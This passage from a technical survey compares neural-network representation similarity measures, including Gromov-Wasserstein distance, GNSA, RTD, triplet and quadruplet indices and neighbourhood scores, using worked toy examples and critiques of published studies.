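Suppose two classifiers each receive 1,000 photographs, 100 from each of ten classes. Each classifier maps all photographs of a class to a single point, and its ten points are at distance 1 from one another. The ten points of one classifier can be matched to those of the other in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, all with mismatch 0. Shuffling the photographs within a class also leaves the mismatch at 0. Every relabelling that keeps the groups together is therefore optimal, and which one a solver returns depends on its starting plan. If there is only one photograph per class, every relabelling is optimal.

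If the second classifier sorts the photographs into ten groups of 100 at random, GW is still 0, because the distance matrix still has ten groups, all equally far apart. But two photographs that share a group in the first model now share one in the second only by chance. At the true pairing the mismatch is about 0.18, the chance that one model puts a pair of photographs together and the other separates it (0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1). The even plan, which contains no information about the inputs, gives the same 0.18. GW therefore treats the two models as identical, even though a comparison that respects the pairing would show them to be unrelated.

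No trained classifier has exactly equal distances between classes. Cats usually lie nearer to dogs than to lorries, and such differences break the ties between relabellings. But as a layer's distances become more equal, smaller differences determine which relabelling is optimal, and the optimal plan becomes less meaningful.

### Recovering the pairing

The remedy is to look at the transport plan as well as the value. If both networks received the same inputs, the true pairing is known, and the matching rate is the share of inputs that the plan matches to themselves. A random one-to-one matching gets one input right on average, regardless of the number of inputs, so the chance level for 1,000 inputs is 0.1%.

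A high matching rate is much stronger evidence than a low GW value. The solver reconstructs the pairing from distances alone, which is possible only if most inputs have a distinctive position among the others and have it in both networks. The test is valid only if the solver does not start from the true pairing. In the toy case, a solver that started there would stay there and yield a perfect matching rate, even though the optimal plan matches only b correctly.

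A low matching rate is harder to interpret. The networks may differ, the solver may have stopped at a poor plan, or the structure may be so symmetrical that no method could tell the inputs apart. If the classes are equidistant, for example, even two copies of the same network would fail the test. A sensible control is to align a network with a slightly noisy copy of itself. If that fails too, the test cannot distinguish similar networks from different ones on those inputs. Counting near misses also helps, because a plan that matches each dog photograph to a different dog photograph has recovered the categories but not the individual images.

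Researchers who compare models with human judgements have used this test the most. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compared how people with typical and atypical colour vision, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge the similarity of colours. They scored each pair of similarity tables twice, by RSA's usual rank correlation and by the matching rate of a GW plan. The second score is stricter, because two tables can correlate well even when many colours are interchangeable.

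*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the test to THINGS, a collection of object images with human similarity judgements. A version of CLIP, which learns from images with captions, aligned well with the human structure without any labels. A version of SimCLR, which learns from images alone, aligned poorly, and the study concludes that its representations lack the fine-grained structure of human ones. The plans were the best of many runs, so a failed search is a less likely explanation for the poor alignment, but still a possible one.

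A third study, *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), compares people with multimodal language models and adds a step before the alignment. It ranks the similarities in each matrix and replaces each value in one matrix with the value of the same rank in the other. Both matrices then contain the same values, so any remaining mismatch comes from how the values are arranged. Without such a step, a GW value reflects differences in both the values and their arrangement. If one network has many more long distances than the other, GW is high under every plan, because relabelling cannot change which distances a matrix contains.

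*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a paired distance alongside GW. It compares the text that language models produce rather than their activations, so it concerns functional similarity. For each prompt, it measures how far apart two models' responses lie in a common embedding space, and separately computes GW between the two clouds of responses to 256 prompts. Two models with a low GW and a large paired distance would respond differently to the same prompts, but their response clouds would have similar shapes.

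### Layers within one network

Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, proposed using GW distance to divide a network into groups of layers that do similar things. They knew of no earlier use of GW for this purpose. Layers with a low GW distance between them would belong to the same group, and a jump in the distance would mark a boundary between groups.

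Gao and colleagues first tested a small transformer on a three-step task: add b to a and take the remainder after division by 59, add b to the result and take the remainder after division by 31, then add b again and take the remainder after division by 17. They trained the transformer's three blocks one after another, each to produce the result of the next step. They then computed the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance between the correct results and 93 intermediate representations. Each computation took 5 seconds on a sample of 1,000 inputs and 2 minutes on all 3,600.

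GW correctly matched the first result to the output of block 1, at a distance of 0.02, and the second to the output of block 2, at 0.03. It only narrowed down the location of the final result, for which nine representations tied at about 0.04. One of the nine was the output of block 2, which training had fitted to the second result.

They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 12 blocks, to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. Before fine-tuning, the blocks hardly differed. Afterwards, clustering the GW distances gave two groups, blocks 1 to 8 and blocks 9 to 12. This agrees with other findings that fine-tuning mostly alters late layers. CKA showed similar groups, with more variation within them, so GW added little to the main finding here.

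The result may also depend less on matching than it seems to. Gao and colleagues plotted histograms of the distances between reviews in each block, and these start to change at block 9. Relabelling cannot change a histogram, so this change alone would raise GW. They also found that reviews change neighbours from block to block. For three reviews, the five nearest neighbours in different blocks had an average overlap of 0.26 or 0.27, where 1 means the same five. GW can account for such changes too, as they write, but only when no relabelling can undo them. In the toy case, b's nearest neighbour changes from a to c and GW stays at 0.

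All layers of a network receive the same inputs, so the pairing is known in these experiments, but GW discards it. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) give some idea of how much this matters in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They used CKA to study how much the layers of language models repeat one another, and added GW as a check. For each of three models, they took 256 passages of text, divided every layer's distance matrix by its mean, and computed GW for every pair of layers with a conditional-gradient solver. They then rank-correlated the results with CKA.

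| Rank correlation | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW with CKA | −0.47 | −0.68 | −0.86 |
| GW with layer gap | +0.44 | +0.54 | +0.45 |
| CKA with layer gap | −0.82 | −0.89 | −0.48 |

As expected, layer pairs with a high CKA tend to have a low GW, and GW tends to grow with the number of layers between them. GW and CKA agree closely for the smallest model and moderately for OLMo. In the two larger models, GW also follows the layer gap much less closely than CKA does.

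Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different aspects of the geometry. Their results may differ because GW found relabellings that hide real changes between distant layers, or because the solver stopped at poor plans for some pairs. The measures also weight inputs differently, and CKA is sensitive to a few outlying ones. The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations. A good first step would be to compute the mismatch at the true pairing for the same pairs of layers, since this involves no search or relabelling.

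Gahtan and colleagues kept CKA as their main measure because they could calibrate it by deriving the value to expect if every layer added an update unrelated to all the others. They know of no such formula for GW, so they have no baseline to compare a GW value of, say, 0.1 against.

### Choosing a vision encoder

A vision-language model usually joins a vision encoder, which turns images into vectors, to a separately trained language model. A small connecting network learns to translate between them, and further training adjusts the whole model. Li and colleagues needed about 8.5 hours on eight processors to test one encoder. They asked whether GW between the two networks' representations, which takes about a minute to compute, could predict which encoder would work best.

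They sampled 1,000 images with captions, fed the images to the encoder and the captions to the language model, and computed an angle-based distance matrix for each. They rescaled one matrix so that the medians matched, then ran a conditional-gradient solver with absolute rather than squared differences. They did not tell the solver which caption belonged to which image. They did this for 18 encoders, trained the full models, and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks. The table gives the average score of the encoder that each method selected. "Large" encoders have at least 500 million parameters, and accuracy is how well an encoder classifies images without special training. Mutual k-NN is the average share of an input's nearest neighbours that two representations have in common.

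| Language model and encoders | GW | Accuracy | RSA | Mutual k-NN | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, large | 66.43 | 64.63 | 62.92 | 64.63 | 66.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, small | 64.36 | 64.36 | 61.31 | 61.31 | 64.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, large | 61.38 | 60.67 | 58.30 | 57.98 | 61.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, small | 61.31 | 61.31 | 56.19 | 56.19 | 61.31 |
| Qwen, other training data, large | 65.94 | 62.71 | 62.71 | 62.27 | 65.94 |
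| Qwen, other training data, small | 65.56 | 65.56 | 59.90 | 59.90 | 65.56 |

Selecting by GW found the best encoder all six times, while selecting by accuracy found it three times. This is the most impressive practical result for GW on neural networks so far, but the six successes are not independent. Li and colleagues found that encoders rank in much the same order whichever language model they join. That makes it easier to choose an encoder, but it weakens the explanation that GW measures how compatible a particular encoder is with a particular language model. Some property of the encoder alone might account for the result.

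The correlations are less impressive than the results in the table. Across 14 encoders joined to Qwen, GW had an absolute correlation of 0.66 with the final score, compared with 0.61 for mutual k-NN, 0.48 for RSA and 0.46 for accuracy. (The correlation for mutual k-NN was in the wrong direction, as models with more shared neighbours tended to score worse.) With only 14 points, a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.2 and 0.9, so GW's lead over RSA is uncertain.

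Li and colleagues attribute the advantage over RSA to flexibility, since RSA fixes the match between images and captions in advance. But the fixed match is the correct one. RSA also uses a correlation, whereas the transport method adds up absolute differences after rescaling. Li and colleagues don't compare against the same sum of absolute differences computed at the known pairs, so one can't tell whether the freedom to rematch helps or hurts.

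The paper also has a theorem linking GW to how hard the translation between the networks is to learn. Let g be the best possible map from image vectors to text vectors. The theorem limits how much g can stretch distances:

L ≤ 1 + (2ρ + GW_∞)/r.

L is the largest stretch factor, and r is the smallest distance between two different images. GW_∞, a worst-case version of GW, is the largest difference in distance under the best plan, and ρ is the largest distance between g(x) and the text that the plan matches to image x.

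For the proof, suppose the plan matches images x and x′ to texts y and y′. The distances from g(x) to y and from y′ to g(x′) are each at most ρ. The distance from y to y′ exceeds the distance from x to x′ by at most GW_∞. Adding these bounds and dividing by the distance between the images, which is at least r, gives the limit.

Everything depends on ρ. The map g is the best one for the real pairs, and it sends a photograph of a dog to somewhere near captions about dogs. If the plan matches that photograph to a caption about trains, ρ is large and the limit is uselessly loose, even with GW_∞ at 0. The theorem therefore supports the use of GW only to the extent that the plan recovers something close to the true pairing. (The experiments used an average over differences and not the worst case, so the theorem covers them only loosely in any event.)

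### Language models and brain recordings

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared the layers of the language model OPT-2.7b with fMRI recordings of six people who read 243 sentences. OPT-2.7b gave the best linear predictions of brain activity among the 19 transformers in the study. Parra computed a table of dissimilarities between the sentences for each person and each layer, divided each table by its mean, and calculated GW between each person's table and each layer's table.

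GW fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones, while CKA rose to a peak between 0.61 and 0.87 at the end. Parra then removed the model's positional encodings, which encode word order. GW spiked in the middle layers, and CKA was much lower. Both measures therefore indicate that the representations were more similar in later layers and less similar without positional encodings.

Parra concludes that GW independently proves the similarity between the model and the brain. The evidence for this is weaker than for the CKA result. In a regression relating the study's measures to one another, CKA had a clearly significant coefficient and GW did not (p = 0.1). GW would also fall if the late layers merely had a spread of distances more like that of the recordings, with no correspondence between individual sentences. The matching rate, which would be 1 in 243 by chance, would distinguish the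 two cases.

Parra's control for language was a set of models trained on protein sequences, which predicted almost none of the brain activity. That control used linear prediction, so GW needs its own control. The usual null baseline for RSA shuffles the sentences in one of the two distance matrices and recomputes the score. Shuffling doesn't change the GW value, which is the same for every order of the sentences. A useful baseline for GW has to change the distances themselves, for instance by using an untrained network or by reassigning the existing distances to random pairs of sentences. Reassigning them may produce a matrix that no set of points could have.

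## Comparing distance matrices input by input

When two networks have received the same inputs, one can skip the search for a transport plan, subtract one distance matrix from the other and average the differences. Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024), in *Normalized Space Alignment*, turn this subtraction into a measure called global normalized space alignment, or GNSA. (The method also has a local part, which concerns neighbourhoods.) Because one network's distances may be larger throughout, they first divide each matrix by the length of that network's longest activation vector. With r_X and r_Y for these two lengths,

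GNSA(X, Y) = (1/n²) Σ |A_ij / r_X − B_ij / r_Y|,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of inputs.

In the toy case with three inputs on a line, the farthest input lies at 3 in both models, so r_X = r_Y = 3. After scaling, the distances ab and bc each differ by 1/3 between the models, and ac agrees. Each pair counts twice, so the differences add up to 4/3, and dividing by 9 gives 4/27, or about 0.15. GW is 0 for these models because it allows a and c to be swapped, which GNSA does not.

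Averaging over the distances from each input separately gives 1/9 for a, 2/9 for b and 1/9 for c. The value is largest for b, the input that the two models place differently. These separate values are useful when only some of the inputs are altered.

GNSA satisfies the triangle inequality because, after scaling, each representation is a list of n² numbers, and the average absolute difference between two lists is a distance. The measure discards the point cloud's orientation and overall size. It keeps the sizes of the differences, so long distances have most of the influence. If photographs form ten tight classes of equal size, about nine in ten pairs contain photographs from different classes. Rearranging the photographs within each class changes only short distances, so it barely changes the average.

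### The choice of origin

The scaling factor r_X is a distance from the origin, so adding the same vector to every row of X changes r_X but leaves the distance matrix A unchanged. If we add 3 to every activation of model X, the inputs move to 3, 4 and 6, and r_X doubles to 6. The GNSA between model X and this shifted copy is 2/9, or 0.22. That is more than the 0.15 between models X and Y, although the copy has exactly the same distances as the original. Shifting both models a long way lowers the GNSA between them. For X and Y, adding 100 to every activation reduces it from 0.15 to 0.004.

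Subtracting each column's mean first removes this problem. In the toy case, the longest centred vector then has length 5/3 in both models, and GNSA becomes 4/15, or 0.27. Ebadulla and colleagues claim that the measure does not distinguish a cloud from a translated copy, which is true only with centring. Their appendix describes the origin as the point around which the inputs are centred. A worked example there gives a GNSA of 0, which is correct after centring, but the coordinates as printed give about 0.28. In the appendix, they also divide by twice the length of the longest vector, which halves every score. Two published GNSA values are comparable only if both studies used the same centring and the same divisor.

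The choice may have affected a result of Ebadulla and colleagues' own. They compressed Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, into short codes by several methods and compared the codes with the original pictures. For principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variation, distances between codes had a correlation of 0.978 with the original distances. For UMAP, a method often used to draw maps of data, the correlation was only 0.592. Yet PCA had the worse GNSA, 0.172 against UMAP's 0.142. Uncentred pictures could explain this, because PCA returns centred codes, whereas pixel values that run from 0 to 1 leave the origin far from the average picture. This explanation is a guess that they did not test.

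A single distant input can also determine r_X for the whole matrix. Ebadulla and colleagues recommend dividing by a high quantile of the vector lengths instead, such as the 98th percentile.

GNSA has no fixed baseline for unrelated representations. In a high-dimensional space, random points all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so two unrelated sets of points have similar distance matrices. A rough calculation gives a GNSA of about 0.05 for two independent sets of 1,000 normally distributed points in 500 dimensions. A small value is therefore weak evidence of shared structure unless it is compared with the GNSA of unrelated representations that have the same spread of distances.

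### Representation topology divergence

Representation topology divergence (RTD) compares how inputs merge into groups rather than the distances themselves. Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, divide each distance matrix by its 90th percentile, link all inputs closer than some threshold, and gradually raise the threshold. They do this for one network and for a combined graph, which links two inputs if they are close in either network. RTD adds up the lengths of the threshold intervals over which the combined graph has joined groups that the single network still keeps apart. In the toy case, before rescaling, model X links a to b at threshold 1 and adds c at threshold 2, while the combined graph joins all three at 1, which gives an interval of length 1. The total can depend on the order of the networks, so the final score averages both orders.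 Klabunde and colleagues report that by default it also averages over ten samples of 500 inputs. RTD discards most of the detail about distances within groups that have already formed. It is 0 for representations that are equivalent in this sense, but it has no upper limit and depends on the sample size, so *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) proposes a normalised alternative. A variant that takes less computation can also order representations differently. When *RTD-Lite* (2025) compares a single cluster of points with arrangements of 2 to 12 clusters, RTD rises with each added cluster while the variant falls.

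GNSA depends less on sample size than RTD because it is an average. Ebadulla and colleagues compared the outputs of two graph networks that classify nodes, drawing repeated samples of 200 or 500 nodes. The mean GNSA over the samples approached the value for the full data, while the mean RTD did not. Their proof that the mean GNSA should do this uses the full data's r_X and r_Y in every sample. Recomputing them from each sample tends to give slightly higher scores, because a sample often misses the longest vector.

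### Matching layers and deleting components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, suggested two simple checks for a measure of this kind. It should rate corresponding layers of two networks as similar if the networks differ only in their random starting weights. It should also give a large difference when important information is deleted from a representation. Ebadulla and colleagues ran both checks on ResNet-18 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

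The first check used two networks trained from different starting weights and compared every layer of one with every layer of the other. Each layer should be most similar to its counterpart. RTD did not show this pattern in the last two layers, and CKA did not show it in layer five, while GNSA came close to it throughout. The check covered only one pair of networks, and the sampling differed between measures. GNSA was computed on 4,000 images and RTD on ten samples of 400.

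The deletion check removes principal components, the directions of variation in the point cloud, starting with those along which the inputs vary least. It then measures the dissimilarity between the original representation and what remains. The change counts as detectable once this dissimilarity exceeds the dissimilarity between two networks with different starting weights. The detection threshold is the percentage of components deleted by that point, so a lower threshold means a more sensitive measure.

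The average thresholds were 90.25% for GNSA, 96% for RTD and 99% for CKA. In a layer with 512 components, GNSA would reach its threshold with about 50 components left, RTD with about 20 and CKA with about 5.

These percentages count components, and the components differ enormously in size. For CKA one can work out the effect of a deletion exactly. If λ stands for the variance along a component, the CKA between a representation and its reduced version is

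√(Σ λ² over the remaining components / Σ λ² over all components).

In a layer with one component of variance 10 and 99 components of variance 0.1, the small components together hold about half of the variance. Deleting all 99 still leaves the layer's CKA with the original at 0.995, because CKA squares the variances, which makes the small ones negligible. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) similarly proves that the effect of altering one component on CKA depends on the square of that component's variance, whereas the effect on a score closely related to the Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself.

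CKA can still be sensitive to deletion with a threshold of 99%. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested artificial data with a few dominant components, deleting the largest first, and CKA fell from 1 to 0.27 after that first deletion.

Whether a threshold is too high depends on what the deleted components were useful for. Ding and colleagues measured this on BERT by training a linear classifier on the remaining activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. With every component present, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table lists the thresholds for BERT beside those for ResNet-18. PWCCA is a measure based on canonical correlation.

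| Measure | Threshold, BERT's last layer | Classifier accuracy at that point | Average threshold, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | not tested |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | not tested |
| GNSA | not tested | not tested | 90.25% |
| RTD | not tested | not tested | 96% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 99% |

By the time CKA detects a change in BERT, most of the information about sentiment is gone. The ResNet-18 results don't include classification accuracies, so it is unclear how much accuracy a classifier would have lost at 90.25%. They also omit the Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues found consistently good. The Procrustes threshold in BERT was 12 points below CKA's, and GNSA's threshold in ResNet-18 was about 9 points below CKA's, so these results don't suggest that GNSA would outperform Procrustes.

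A low threshold alone is not enough. PWCCA has the lowest in the table but fails the layer check badly. It put layer 7 of one BERT model farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues treated both checks as preliminary. Different starting weights sometimes produce real differences in what a network can do, and a measure that detects these differences would do worse on the layer check. In their main experiments, they therefore tested whether dissimilarity scores track measured differences in accuracy, but Ebadulla and colleagues adopted only the two preliminary checks.

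### The order of distances

GNSA needs a scaling factor because it subtracts distances from different networks. One can avoid this by asking only which of two distances is longer. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, define two scores on this principle. The triplet similarity index (TSI) takes an input i and two others, j and k, and asks whether i is closer to j or to k. It is the share of all such triplets for which both networks give the same answer, counting a tie as a third possible answer:

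TSI(X, Y) = share of triplets with sign(A_ij − A_ik) = sign(B_ij − B_ik).

In the toy case, the order of the two neighbours differs between the models only for b, so the TSI is 2/3. With three inputs, this score is poor evidence of similarity, because half of the six ways to relabel one model's inputs give a TSI of at least 2/3.

A TSI of 0.8 means that a randomly drawn triplet has an 80% chance of having the same order in both networks. Rotating, translating or scaling either representation doesn't change TSI, so centring is unnecessary. However, TSI ignores how much longer one distance is than another. If input c in model X moves from 3 to 10, the nearer of the other two inputs stays the same for every input. The TSI between the old and new versions is therefore 1, while GNSA with the coordinates as given is about 0.10.

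TSI also never compares two distances that have no input in common. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) does. It checks whether i is closer to j than k is to l, which takes four different inputs, so it is undefined for the toy case, which has only three. Suppose four inputs lie at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is very large, and the last one moves to D + 0.5. Every input keeps its order of neighbours, so the TSI is 1. But the gap in the right-hand pair goes from twice the gap in the left-hand pair to half of it. Four inputs can be split into two pairs in three ways, and two of the three comparisons reverse, so the QSI is 1/3. Soares and colleagues obtain the same value by moving the last input to D + 1, which produces ties instead of reversals.

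QSI is less new than it looks. Kendall's rank correlation τ is the share of comparisons on which two lists agree minus the share on which they disagree. Soares and colleagues show that, when there are no ties, applying it to all the distances in A and B gives

(τ + 1)/2 = 4/(n + 1) · TSI + (n − 3)/(n + 1) · QSI.

The left-hand side is RSA with Kendall's correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 inputs, TSI has a weight of 0.4% on the right-hand side, so QSI is practically the same measure as this form of RSA. TSI weights the comparisons differently and can give a different result.

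Counting triplets one by one takes time proportional to n³, though a sorting method reduces this to roughly n² log n. Sampling is faster still, because about 18,500 random triplets are enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many inputs there are.

### A baseline of one half

For two unrelated representations without ties, the expected TSI and QSI are both 1/2, regardless of the number of inputs or the width of the layers. Swapping j and k reverses the answer in one representation, and if the other is independent of it, agreement and disagreement are equally likely. Soares and colleagues checked the expected value by drawing pairs of unrelated random point sets with different numbers of points and dimensions. TSI and QSI stayed near 0.5. Together, CKA and two measures based on canonical correlation covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and some unrelated sets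 looked nearly identical.

Scores below one half are possible. Soares and colleagues found by exhaustive search that the lowest possible TSI for points on a line is 0 with three or four inputs, 0.13 with five and 0.17 with six. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the minimum keeps rising towards one half as the number of inputs grows.

The baseline also assumes that the two representations are unrelated, which is not quite true when both networks receive the same photographs. Even an untrained network tends to place near-identical photographs close together, so a score above 0.5 may partly reflect the photographs. The effect was small in one experiment by Soares and colleagues, where a vision transformer at the start of training scored about 0.5 against its own final state.

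Ties are a bigger problem for classifiers. If p_X and p_Y are the chances that a random triplet is tied in each representation, the expected score for unrelated representations is

p_X p_Y + ½ (1 − p_X)(1 − p_Y).

Suppose again that two classifiers each collapse 1,000 photographs into ten equally distant points, with unrelated groupings. A triplet is tied when j and k are both in i's group or both outside it, which happens with probability of about 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. The expected TSI is then 0.82² + ½ · 0.18², or about 0.69. Someone who compared that with one half would wrongly conclude that the two classifiers had much in common. Real activations seldom tie exactly, but rounding them or repeating the same input can create ties. The baseline then has to be calculated from the formula.

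## Comparing and transporting neighbourhoods

The triplet score gives near and far inputs equal weight, but the near ones often matter more, because an input's closest neighbours show what a network treats as the same kind of thing. A photograph's neighbourhood can match across two networks in several ways. The same photographs may lie nearest to it, the distances to those photographs may grow in the same proportions, or the list of distances may be similar with different photographs at each distance. Researchers have defined scores for each kind of match, and the same two networks can score high on one and low on another.

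### Shared neighbours

Let N_X(i) be the set of the k inputs closest to input i in representation X, leaving out i itself, and N_Y(i) the corresponding set in Y. Mutual k-NN is the average share of neighbours in common:

mutual k-NN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Jaccard overlap instead divides the number of shared inputs by the number in at least one of the two sets. If the sets share m inputs, mutual k-NN is m/k and Jaccard overlap is m/(2k − m). With five of ten neighbours shared, the scores are 0.5 and 0.33. Averaged over inputs, the two scores can rank networks differently. If the two sets share all ten neighbours for half of the inputs and none for the other half, both averages are 0.5. If they share five for every input, mutual k-NN still averages 0.5 but Jaccard overlap averages 0.33.

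In the toy case with three inputs on a line, only b has a different nearest neighbour in the two models, so both scores are 2/3 at k = 1. At k = 2 both scores are 1, because each input's neighbours are the other two inputs in both models. With n inputs, k = n − 1 always gives a perfect score, and unrelated representations share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, so scores at different values of k are not comparable.

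Klabunde and colleagues note that studies usually choose neighbours by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle at the origin between two activation vectors. Rotating or scaling the activations does not change these angles, but translating them can.

Neither score depends on the order of the neighbours. A rank-based score in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues does, and it gives the most weight to inputs near the top of both lists. But it uses only the neighbours that appear in both lists. If nine of ten neighbours differ and the one shared neighbour comes first in both lists, the score for that input is 1, the maximum. One of the surveyed measures multiplies this score by the Jaccard overlap, which lowers it to 1/19 here.

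### Graph-based similarity

In *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that linear CKA in effect compares two graphs. Each input is a node, and every pair of inputs is joined by an edge weighted by their inner product. They suspected that the many edges between unrelated inputs add noise. Their graph-based similarity uses cosines as weights and keeps, for each input, only the edges to the k most similar inputs. Each input then has a vector of edge weights, with zeros for the dropped edges. The score is the cosine between an input's vectors in the two networks, averaged over all inputs.

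This is close to mutual k-NN. If all the retained weights are equal and two rows share m of their k neighbours, the cosine between the rows is m/k. If the weights are unequal, more similar neighbours contribute more to the cosine.

Chen and colleagues tested the measure on layer matching, the first of the two checks in the previous section. They trained ten networks for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10 and used 500 images for the comparison. Graph-based similarity matched layers more accurately than linear CKA. The choice of k made little difference. Accuracy at k = 1 was less than 6% lower than at k = 10, and keeping every edge lowered it only slightly.

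They then fixed k at 5 and reduced the number of images. With five images, fewer than the ten classes in the dataset, the measure still matched over 84.4% of the layers in ResNet18 and over 61.0% in VGG16. Guessing among VGG16's 13 convolutional layers would succeed about 8% of the time. But at k = 5, a graph of five images links every image to every other, so no neighbours were selected and the matching must have relied on the cosine values. Layer matching is therefore too easy a test to show that neighbourhoods are what identifies a layer. CKA provides better evidence for dropping weak edges, since with two of its kernels it matched layers significantly better on sparse graphs.

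Chen and colleagues also used the graphs to follow adversarial inputs through several networks and to look for functional similarity. To measure functional similarity, they computed the share of triangles of linked images in which all three images belong to one class. This share rises with depth. In networks stitched together from the lower half of one model and the upper half of another, the share was higher when training on more data had made the lower half more useful. The measure requires class labels and describes one layer at a time, so two layers can have the same share even if each image has different neighbours in them.

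### Local shape

The local part of normalized space alignment, LNSA, compares how distances grow around each input. Ebadulla and colleagues base it on local intrinsic dimension, which is the dimension of the data near a point. The rate at which neighbours accumulate as the radius grows gives this dimension. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points if they fill a flat sheet evenly, and eight times as many if they fill a solid evenly.

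For input i with neighbours j_1 to j_k in order of distance, the standard estimate of the reciprocal of this dimension is

q = (1/k) Σ log(A_{i j_k} / A_{i j_m}),

with the sum over m from 1 to k. Each term compares the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours with the distance to another one. In a space of high dimension the k distances are nearly equal, so q is close to 0.

LNSA compares the two networks on the same neighbours. It selects the k nearest neighbours of i in Y and computes q from their distances in Y, then computes q again for the same inputs, in the same order, from their distances in X. One half of the score is the squared difference between the two values, averaged over all inputs. The other half repeats the calculation with neighbours selected in X.

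The toy case needs k = 2, because at k = 1 the only term is log 1 = 0. For input b, model Y has c at distance 1 and a at distance 2, so q = ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35. Model X has c at distance 2 and a at distance 1, so the same formula gives −0.35. A dimension cannot be negative, so the minus sign shows only that the neighbours have changed order. The squared difference is 0.48 for b and 0.12 for each of a and c, averaging 0.24. Selecting the neighbours in X adds another 0.24, so the LNSA is 0.48. Two thirds of it comes from b, the input that the models place differently.

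LNSA is invariant to scaling because it uses only ratios of distances. It also reduces k distances to one number, which loses information. If three neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 in one network and at 2, 1 and 4 in the other, q is the same for both. More seriously, LNSA is undefined for a classifier that maps several photographs to one point, because a distance of zero makes the logarithm infinite.

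Ebadulla and colleagues prove that the score is symmetric, never negative, and 0 for two identical representations, but not that it satisfies the triangle inequality. They compared networks with the global part alone and used the local part, LNSA, only in training objectives for compressing data, so their experiments don't show how well LNSA separates trained models. Training in small batches also changes what LNSA measures. If a batch holds a tenth of the data, on average only one of an input's ten nearest neighbours is in it, so the neighbourhood selected from the batch is much wider than the true one.

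### Matching inputs by their distances

Transport between neighbourhoods starts from the rows of the distance matrices. Row i of A lists the distances from input i to every input, including the distance of 0 to itself. Sorting the row discards which distance belongs to which input and leaves a distribution of n distances, each with weight 1/n.

We can compare any row of A with any row of B in this form. Because the distances lie on a line, the left-to-right sweep used earlier for grain finds the optimal plan. This plan matches the smallest distance in one row to the smallest in the other, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. The 1-Wasserstein distance C_ij between the two rows is the average absolute difference between matched entries. This table gives C for the toy case, with the sorted distances beside each input.

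| | a in Y: 0, 2, 3 | b in Y: 0, 1, 2 | c in Y: 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in X: 0, 1, 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| b in X: 0, 1, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| c in X: 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under the true pairing, the costs are on the diagonal and average 2/9. Input b is the only one that the models place differently, but its cost is 0 because it lies at distances 1 and 2 from the others in both models. The whole cost falls on a and c, so someone using these costs to find the altered input would pick the wrong ones, whereas GNSA and LNSA both give b the largest value.

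One can also find the matching with an ordinary transport plan, using C as the cost matrix. In the toy case, this matches a to c, b to b and c to a, at a total cost of 0. GW gives the same matching and is also 0.

### A lower bound on Gromov-Wasserstein

The cost under free matching is never higher than GW. To see this, take GW with absolute instead of squared differences, so that a plan T has the mismatch

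Σ |A_ik − B_jl| T_ij T_kl.

For a fixed pair of inputs i and j, the sum over k and l is the cost of moving the distances in row i of A onto those in row j of B under the plan T. No plan has a cost below C_ij, so this inner sum is at least C_ij. The whole mismatch is therefore at least Σ C_ij T_ij, which is at least the minimum of that sum over all transport plans, the cost under free matching. This holds for every T, including the plan that GW selects. The same steps work for squared differences if C_ij is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance.

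This is Mémoli's third lower bound, which *Weisfeiler-Lehman meets Gromov-Wasserstein* (2022) writes as one transport problem nested inside another. *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) proves that the bound satisfies the triangle inequality.

GW uses one plan to determine both which inputs match and which distances to compare. The bound is easier to compute because it allows a separate inner plan for every pair i and j, even if these plans contradict one another. Each inner problem then reduces to sorting, and the outer one is a linear program. For 1,000 inputs, filling in the table C takes roughly a billion elementary steps, and solving a single assignment problem then gives the best matching. Unlike a GW solver's answer, the result doesn't depend on a starting plan.

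The lower bound is also useful for computing GW itself, because a GW solver returns only an upper bound. If both bounds are high, every plan has a large mismatch, so the solver's high value is not due to a poor search. If the bounds are equal, the solver has found an optimal plan. In the toy case, both are 0.

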